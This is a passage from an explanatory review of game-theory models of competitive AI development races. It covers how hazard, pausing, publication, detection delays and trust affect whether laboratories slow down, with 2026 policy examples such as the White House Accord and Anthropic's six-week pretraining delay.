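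The hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives, rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Going slower therefore means reaching each stage with more safety knowledge but also spending longer there.

Gan combines these two effects in the "value of a month", or how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period. A laboratory acting alone calculates differently, but a common rule that sets one research share for everybody would keep slowing laboratories down until this value reached 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount the future.

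1. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because its two rivals carry on as before.
2. Delay costs it 0.25% in discounting and another 2.5% because its chance of winning commercial leadership falls.
3. It therefore accepts another month only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75%, which requires a value of about 8.3%.

The common rule avoids both distortions because all the laboratories slow down together and each keeps the same chance of leading. The table shows the outcomes in Gan's main example. The 37 months in the second row comes from applying the model's formula for arrival dates.

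| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but they still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

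The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize, rather than from ignoring harm to others, depends on which is removed first. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

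The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. Neither force alone would lead the laboratories to put even 5% of their computing power into capability research.

If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap when done before addressing the ignored harm, and 20% when done after. The average is 44%, so ignored harm accounts for more of the danger than the contest does.

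As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the risk depends on how much a lead improves a laboratory's chance of winning. Halving the effect of a head start lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. The risk also rises from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four, if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may each race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

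### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the group judges that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan uses this figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

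Other inputs are assumptions, including that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half of what they stand to gain, and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that a 50% research share is an equilibrium. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, a plausible figure that nobody has measured. The model shows how strong the contest must be if laboratories race this hard, but it is not evidence that they will.

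In the model, the common rule's 69 months depends heavily on the value of waiting. If safety research taught the laboratories nothing, they would not slow down at all, whether racing or under a common rule. In the main example, half of the normal safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. The laboratories can therefore do almost no capability research for years while their computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold, until 0.06% of it is enough to finish that research. This is closer to a long pause than to a slowdown. The example also assumes that investors would keep paying for new chips at the same rate while the systems barely improved.

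In some cases no contest strength makes the assumed 50% research share an equilibrium. One is a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months. Squeezing a 75% risk into fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so moving through quickly avoids more risk and delay becomes less valuable. This case is plausible, because the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch of progress run from 9 to 18 months. However, the main conclusion still holds. If the contest keeps its original strength, a 9-month takeoff leads the laboratories to race even harder, with a 77% risk compared with about 10% under a common rule.

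The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Discounting and ignored harm alone then push laboratories past a 50% research share, so the contest is not needed to explain it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they are not directly comparable. The fit also fails if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful systems in use rather than from training new ones, or if a safety regime cannot bring the risk down to 49%.

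### What one laboratory can achieve alone

If only one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, the risk falls much less than it does under the rule itself. The two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that Gan finds when the rule binds everyone. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves a similar proportion of the reduction possible when all three take part. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

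In this model, the three laboratories would not keep a promise to go at the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. But each laboratory chooses one research share for the entire period, so it cannot make its restraint depend on what it sees its rivals doing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

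- controls for tracking what its models can do and how well they are aligned, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an agreement to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step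 in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could reduce the danger by getting laboratories to do more safety work, but they would offset part of the improvement by going faster, as in the models of risk compensation discussed earlier. The table shows what happens if every laboratory has to spend more of its computing power on safety.

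| Share for safety | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If audits instead made each month of safety research 25% more productive, the risk would drop to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. But they would raise their research share to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

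The size of this reaction is doubtful. In the last row of the table, safety and capability research together use all of the laboratories' computing power, leaving none for customers. This can happen because the laboratories in Gan's model do not value income from customers. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less.

In the model, the accord leaves speed unchanged partly because it is represented only as a change in the amount or productivity of safety work. An auditor who found a serious problem, or a board committee willing to stop a release, could delay a company directly. But the accord does not oblige anyone to stop, and it does not require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such delays happen. Making the four layers compulsory would strengthen them but still leave each company free to choose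 its pace. A common limit on speed would go further, though an agreement between competitors to slow down could conflict with competition law. Even the companies' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### What if every laboratory published its discoveries?

In Gan's model, the race slows only under a binding common rule or if all three laboratories publish their capability findings at once. Publication slows them to the pace that the common rule would set, even though nobody limits their speed.

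Publishing all findings removes both of a laboratory's reasons to go too fast. Suppose one laboratory does enough extra research to reach the end of the takeoff period a month sooner on its own. If its findings are private, it gains the whole month and a better chance of winning the prize, but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If all findings are public, the same research moves every laboratory forward by about a third of a month, so its chance of winning stays at one third. It then weighs a third of a month's benefit against a third of the hazard that a joint speed-up would add, which is the same trade-off that the common rule makes.

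Here rivals share their progress, so nobody can get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals only see each other's progress when capabilities are public.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that delays publication keeps a temporary head start. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead raises its odds against each rival by about a quarter. Laboratories also keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to hurry. Foreign competitors can read what domestic laboratories publish, but the model leaves them out, so it cannot show whether openness at home would speed up a race abroad.

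Publishing is also hard to sustain voluntarily. If two laboratories publish everything and the third keeps its discoveries to itself, the third still learns from the other two. Gan presents the result as a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, and does not claim that laboratories would keep to it without enforcement. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation omits the risk that published methods could help criminals or terrorists misuse AI.

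### Sharing knowledge with a laggard that leaves the race

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from 2022, describes a more limited kind of sharing. The leader keeps its newest discoveries and gives older ones to the laggard, which in return stops doing research.

*The IAEA Solution* models two states that decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. A discovery brings ordinary economic benefits and has some chance of being transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss. Research sometimes causes failures that harm both states. Under a pact between them, the laggard stops research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them never changes. If either state breaks the pact, they return to racing permanently.

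Both states can benefit when only the leader does research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives useful technology without paying to develop it. Failures become half as frequent because one state does research instead of two, and the laggard uses only technology that the leader has already tested.

The size of the gap determines whether they keep to the pact. In one example from *The IAEA Solution*, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative.

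| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race | Would stop | Race |

The laggard won't give up its good chance of winning when the gap is small, and the leader stops sharing when the gap is large because it has little to fear.

Lower stakes do not necessarily help. In this example, losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 4 per period. If the reduction were 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would worry less about defeat and would never share. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a worse outcome for the loser always increases the danger, because teams have no way to make a deal.

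The narrow window exists only when the ordinary benefits of AI are in a middle range. If these benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. If they are very large, a race occurs however large or small the gap, because the leader refuses to share whenever the laggard is far enough behind to accept the pact.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop research, but this can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that does no research falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a new race. The laggard foresees this and rejoins the race before the payments stop. The leader, expecting that, may never start paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to rejoin the race remains credible. In Gan's model, a delay in publishing weakens the benefits of openness,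 whereas here the leader's willingness to share depends on keeping its latest discoveries to itself.

The pact can survive some secrecy. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when transformative AI is far off or failures are damaging. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them, but the deal will collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

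*The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency and uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. Some of them were close to being able to build one, and they joined only after the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. The example fits a bargain with laggards that are neither very close to the leaders nor hopelessly far behind.

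The historical evidence is mixed, however. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, since much of the knowledge has both civilian and military uses. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. AI may pose the same problem more severely if older general methods are a large part of what a laggard needs to build a dangerous new system.

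The pact also requires a large concession from the laggard, which must accept that its rival will certainly win. The model assigns no special danger to transformative AI itself, so although the pact reduces accidents along the way, the calculations do not show that the final step would be any safer.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Developers can also learn from a rival's deployment without any agreement. If two systems rely on similar methods, a failure in one suggests that the other may fail too. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can release an AI system now or spend one period testing it first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, while tests give only imperfect evidence. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the later market.

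An invented example shows how these features interact. There is a 60% chance that two firms' systems are both safe and a 40% chance that both are unsafe. A firm earns 5 per period from a safe system and pays 10 in liability if it releases an unsafe one. A firm that releases now loses 1 on average in the first period, but it learns whether to continue and expects to earn 3 in the second. In the rows with a head start, a firm that releases before its rival takes 2.5 of the rival's second-period earnings. Each cell lists the two firms' expected payoffs, starting with the firm that goes first.

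| Tests before release | Head start | Both release now | One goes first | Both wait | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | Worth nothing | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | Each wants the other to go first |
| Reveal nothing | Worth 2.5 | 2, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | Both release now |
| Fully reliable | Worth nothing | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | Both wait |
| Fully reliable | Worth 2.5 | 2, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | Both release now |

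In the first row, the firm that waits benefits from its rival's experiment without running its own. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms would do better if they waited for reliable test results, but each releases early because it fears losing the market.

Choi and colleagues find both problems in their more general model. For a given head start, firms tend to release too early when their systems are fairly likely to be safe. When the systems are riskier, fewer firms go first than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When the risk is high enough, both firms wait, as they would if they decided together.

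When firms' systems are more similar, each firm learns more from a rival's release, which encourages waiting. But similarity also encourages racing, because it raises the chance that both systems are safe, and a head start is most valuable when there is a safe rival to take customers from. Which effect is stronger depends partly on testing. When firms learn more from tests than they would from a rival's release, one firm's early release makes the other more eager to release too. Each may then release only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out.

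When firms wait for each other, the delay may hurt their shareholders without hurting the public. The firms in this model bear only part of the harm they cause, and if the total harm is large, society is usually better off when neither releases early. Choi and colleagues suggest correcting the firms' incentives through liability, smaller head starts and more varied technology, but they doubt that governments can do much about the last two. Firms also can't count on learning from a rival's mistake if, as in Gan's model, one laboratory's catastrophe ends the race for all of them.

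## Can rivals slow down together without a regulator?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. They ask how far two rivals will go if they have no such agreement but can see and respond to each other's moves.

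### Why one simultaneous choice is not enough

In the stag hunt version of the opening example, two laboratories get 2 each if both are careful. But if they choose at the same time, both going fast is also an equilibrium, because a laboratory that is careful while the other goes fast gets 0 instead of 1.

Now suppose laboratory A slows down first and B can see it. B gets 2 by slowing down too and 1 by going fast, so it slows down. A can foresee that it will get 2 instead of 0 by slowing down, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

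If the game is a prisoner's dilemma and moves are final, stopping first doesn't help, because B gets a payoff of 3 by outrunning a careful rival. So a visible stop can solve a problem of trust, but it doesn't remove the rival's temptation to win. The 2013 model can't represent either case because its teams choose only once. Gan's model can't either, because each laboratory fixes its pace for the whole period.

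### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. Each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

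Once a firm's rival has stopped, each further small step by the firm raises all its future profits by some proportion but may also destroy them. The firm should therefore stop as soon as the proportional gain no longer exceeds the hazard of losing them. If further work raises profits at a rate of 50% a year, the firm continues at a hazard of 40% a year and stops at 60%.

Let T be the first level at which two tied firms meet this condition, if each supposes that the other will stay where it is. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm ever goes beyond T. The argument works backwards:

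1. Suppose both firms reach T and A stops. B now faces a rival that stands still, and further progress is no longer worth the hazard. B stops too.
2. A can foresee this, so it knows that by stopping at T it will end the danger for both.
3. If A went on and B did too, A would face the same hazard and also lose profits to B's progress. That is worse than advancing against a rival that stands still, which is already not worthwhile. A therefore stops at T, and so does B.

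There is also a lower bound on how far the last firm to stop will go. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would, which is the level where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. This is because, under the model's assumptions, a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress enlarges the market it can serve at 30% a year. A firm that moves ahead of an equal rival also gains market share, initially at 50% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers and adds the date both firms would choose if they could commit to stopping together.

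| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard by then | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best binding agreement | 1.0 | 30% | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 43% | 44% |
| Upper bound, T | 3.5 | 80% | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms stop at the upper bound at these values. So the race ends without a regulator, but only after a disaster has become likely. The firms go too far because each counts as a gain the market share it could take from the other. Under a binding agreement neither would gain share, so they would stop once the hazard matched the market's 30% growth.

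Greater danger shortens this race. If the hazard were twice as high at every level, the firms would stop after 1.7 years instead of 3.5, and the total chance of disaster would fall from 78% to 63%.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm that stops may have to wait before its rival finds out. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, takes some of the first firm's profits and prolongs the danger. This is a delay in learning what a rival is doing, which is different from learning how capable it is. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, information about capability can make evenly matched states less careful.

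To study the delay, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case in which a firm's profits are proportional to

exp(α × own level − β × rival's level).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so two firms that could see each other perfectly would stop at once. If news travels slowly, however, both racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. This happens when the average delay is longer than

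(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. With the paper's values of α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, the critical delay is 15 years. Even if the hazard were barely above α, it would be 5 years. A laboratory could hardly stop for good without its rivals noticing in that time, so at these values delay alone is a weak obstacle.

Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop gets a little further ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing for a while. But the gain from stopping second shrinks as detection gets faster, while every extra month of racing seriously harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot T on average roughly in proportion to the delay.

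### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each sees some chance that the other will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a developer that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can end the race either by both stopping on the same date, without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows when it finds out. At the longer delays in the table below, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, which creates three zones.

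- **Low trust.** In every equilibrium both firms race until disaster, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Medium trust.** Rational firms may stop together immediately, but racing forever is an equilibrium too, because neither would stop first.
- **High trust.** A firm is willing to stop first if it thinks the race would otherwise continue. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this falls to a quarter each time the odds of rationality double.

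Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it undermines a plan to stop on the same date. Each firm is tempted to keep going a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, and faster detection makes checking easier. If both firms wait to check, neither stops.

The table uses the same values as before. Its last column shows what happens when two rational firms each believe there is a one in twelve (8.3%) chance that the other is rational.

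| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | At most an 89% chance that both race forever |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% | At most a 37% chance that both race forever |

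If the delay is cut from four years to two, the plan to stop together fails, but stopping first is not yet worthwhile. Faster news begins to help only when the delay falls below about seven months. The medium zone disappears once stopping first takes less trust than stopping together, as in the last three rows.

This harm occurs only in a narrow band. In the example, trust above about 12% keeps the firms out of the low zone at any delay. These trust levels are low because the assumed hazard is enormous, with a 63% chance of disaster in a single year, so a firm gives up little by betting on its rival. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would need 13% trust rather than 4.7% to stop first, even if news were instant. More generally, a modest improvement in monitoring may not be worth having if firms are relying on an agreed date.

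### Pausing while safety research catches up

Few proposals ask AI developers to stop forever. If firms could restart, the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* would no longer hold, because the threat to resume could either prolong a race or support an earlier stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore lets two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum) at any time.

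Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a hazard. The hazard continues even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

Racing means developing at full speed in every situation. Under pacing, two tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are past it, they pause, unless they are so far past that waiting is no longer worthwhile. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to slow down and let it.

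Which would two tied firms prefer if they start exactly on the threshold? Profits have the same form as before, with α above β, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ.

1. If both pace, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no danger. In multiples of current annual profit, the future is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] to each firm.
2. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value just as extra discounting would. The future is worth 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].
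3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the second denominator is no smaller than the first, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. If g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, profits grow at 10% a year when both firms race and at 5% when both pace, so the firms prefer to pace if the hazard is at least 5% a year. The discount rate does not affect the comparison.

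If the hazard increases as firms move further above the threshold, the same test applies to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the increasing hazard.

### Will each firm keep to it?

The calculation above compares two futures in which both firms behave alike. Equilibrium instead requires that neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and this test produces two cutoffs.

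The first cutoff concerns a firm that breaks away while its rival is pacing. By racing, the firm can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced, so joint pacing cannot last if racing together is worth more to it than pacing together. If racing together is worth less, the firm does not benefit from breaking away, because its rival sees the move immediately and speeds up too, before the firm has gained a real lead. This cutoff is therefore also (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% in the example.

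The second concerns a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader slows down to speed g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so β does not reduce this loss. If the hazard it avoids is larger than (1 − g)α, which is 15% in the example, the leader slows down anyway, so racing in every situation is not an equilibrium.

The table shows one hazard from each of the three regions, with a discount rate of 20%.

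| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing, but not pacing |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle region, each firm would be a third better off if both paced, yet a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing. A regulator could get both to pace without punishing anyone, by convincing each firm that the other will pace. In the first region, the firms themselves prefer to race, so persuasion would not help.

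That preference reflects only the firms' own interests, because in the model a disaster costs them only their future profits. Both firms would accept a hazard of 3% a year even if the public found it intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted losses to others.

These strategies depend only on current capabilities and the state of safety research. If firms can also respond to past behaviour, they can agree to pace and threaten to race forever once any firm breaks the agreement. When the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same condition as before. Responding to past behaviour therefore does not let the firms pace permanently at a hazard of 3%.

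Faster safety research makes pacing easier because it lets firms move faster without any danger, so they lose less by staying within the limit. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 3%, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium at 10%. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, safety progress can give states a reason to deploy something more dangerous.

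### Starting too late

Firms that are already well above the threshold have less to gain from a pause, so one that would have been in their interest early in the race may not be later. During a pause, their profits stand still, and they remain exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. With the values in the table and a hazard of 10%, two tied firms gain from pausing only if safety research will reach them within about 2.3 years. At a hazard of 20%, they would wait up to 4 years. If the wait is longer, they keep racing, even though both are following the pacing strategy.

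### When new capabilities stay inside the company

AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and stays hidden from the rival.

A firm that secretly races during a lag of L years builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival then races as well, but it cannot close the gap because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed. Breaking away becomes more profitable as the lag grows. In the example, firms can sustain pacing up to the following lags:

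| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Even where pacing can last, all rivals racing is still an equilibrium, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, track it from within. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and gives them access similar to an employee's. But the evaluators' findings would shorten the lag in the model only if they reached Anthropic's rivals. A confidential report to a government would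 shorten it only if the government then warned those rivals.

### Why danger stops this race but not Tan's

In Tan's model, the expected loss from a disaster doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and second, because someone deploys either way. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at T makes its rival stop too. This ends the danger, so the whole hazard counts in favour of stopping.

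In Tan's model, deployment is also a single, irreversible act. By the time a player sees its rival deploy, the damage may be done, and it is too late for the players to match each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development is gradual and the irreversible act is stopping, so a firm that is still advancing can see its rival stop and then stop as well.

The contrast weakens if danger outlasts development. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. A firm then has to live with the existing hazard whatever it does, and only the additional hazard from advancing matters. The stopping condition becomes

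proportional gain from advancing ≤ growth of the hazard/(r + λ),

where the growth of the hazard is the amount it rises per year. A severe but constant hazard no longer stops anyone. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future left to protect. In the earlier example with a gain of 80% a year, the right-hand side never exceeds 40%, so the condition is never met.

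In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard also continues during a pause, but firms may still hold back because safety research eventually removes it. In each of these models, then, a firm that fears disaster holds back only to the extent that doing so will reduce the danger. This condition fits an accident during training better than the theft or misuse of an existing system.

### Anthropic's delay

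In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had chosen to delay its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the company's reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

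The effect on the technology is probably much smaller. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low, but Anthropic continued its research and development during the delay. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland expects that such a wait, if maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

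In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint is most effective when its rival sees it and responds. Anthropic's announcement let its rivals see the delay, and they could choose to match it. But Amodei considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rivals therefore have little reason to expect that Anthropic would stop for good if they did.

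Rivals may also find it hard to tell how much Anthropic has given up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretence. Until a rival can check, it faces the same doubt as the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which must decide whether to slow down before they know whether the other has.

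## When does a population of competing developers need regulation?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models work out in advance how a rival will respond to every move. Evolutionary game theory instead describes a population whose members copy whatever has worked for others, which doesn't require such foresight. Since 2019, The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several colleagues have used it to ask when competing developers become safe on their own, when they need regulation, and when regulation would leave them worse off.

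### How copying replaces calculation

The field dates from 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to contests between animals, as Han (2023) recounts in *Evolutionary game theory*. Animals don't calculate equilibria, but behaviour that pays off leaves more offspring and becomes more common. In models of companies, copying takes the place of reproduction:

1. Each member of the population follows a strategy. Its payoff is the average of what it earns against the others, so its success depends on how common each strategy is.
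2. From time to time, a member A compares its payoff with that of another member, B.
3. A switches to B's strategy with probability 1/[1 + exp(−β(B's payoff − A's payoff))].
4. Occasionally a member tries a strategy at random. Biologists call this mutation.

β measures how strongly payoffs drive copying. If A earns 51 and B earns 76, A copies B's strategy 92% of the time at β = 0.1 and 56% of the time at β = 0.01. Members can therefore copy a worse strategy by mistake.

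Rare mutations sometimes let a new strategy take over a population that would otherwise keep the same one forever. Researchers calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. The developers don't have to know the risks or predict what a rival will do.

### A race between safe and unsafe teams

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) apply this method to an AI race. Pairs of teams from a population of 100 compete to complete W development steps. Working safely costs a team c per round and advances it one step, while working unsafely costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. In each round the two teams share an income b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the teams split if they finish together. An unsafe team also has some chance in each round of being found out and earning nothing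 for that round.

Unsafe work can also cause a setback that wipes out everything the team has earned. The chance is p for a team that never takes precautions and p/2 for one that skips them half the time. Unlike a disaster in the 2013 model, the setback harms only the team that took the risk, so it resembles a ruinous product failure more than a global catastrophe.

Teams can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team works safely in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

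### The two boundaries in a short race

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize, spread over the rounds, is worth far more than the income along the way. In their main example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, compared with an income of 4. Ignoring the income and the cost of safety gives two simple boundaries. The first shows when safety is better for the group:

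1. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round.
2. Two unsafe teams finish together after only W/s rounds. Each keeps its half of the prize with probability 1 − p, so it earns (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round.
3. The safe teams earn more if (1 − p)s is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

The second boundary shows when safety spreads by itself. In a large population, the strategy that earns more when both are equally common is more likely to take over.

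1. An unsafe team always beats a safe one. It earns (1 − p)sB/W per round and the safe team earns nothing.
2. If half of its rivals are safe, a safe team earns B/(4W) on average and an unsafe team earns 3(1 − p)sB/(4W).
3. The safe team earns more if 3(1 − p)s is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safety is better for the group when the setback risk is above about 33%, but it spreads by itself only when the risk is above about 78%. The table gives payoffs per round at this speed, with a safety cost of 1 and a 50% chance per round of catching an unsafe team.

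| Setback risk | Two safe teams | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Two unsafe teams | Better for the group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
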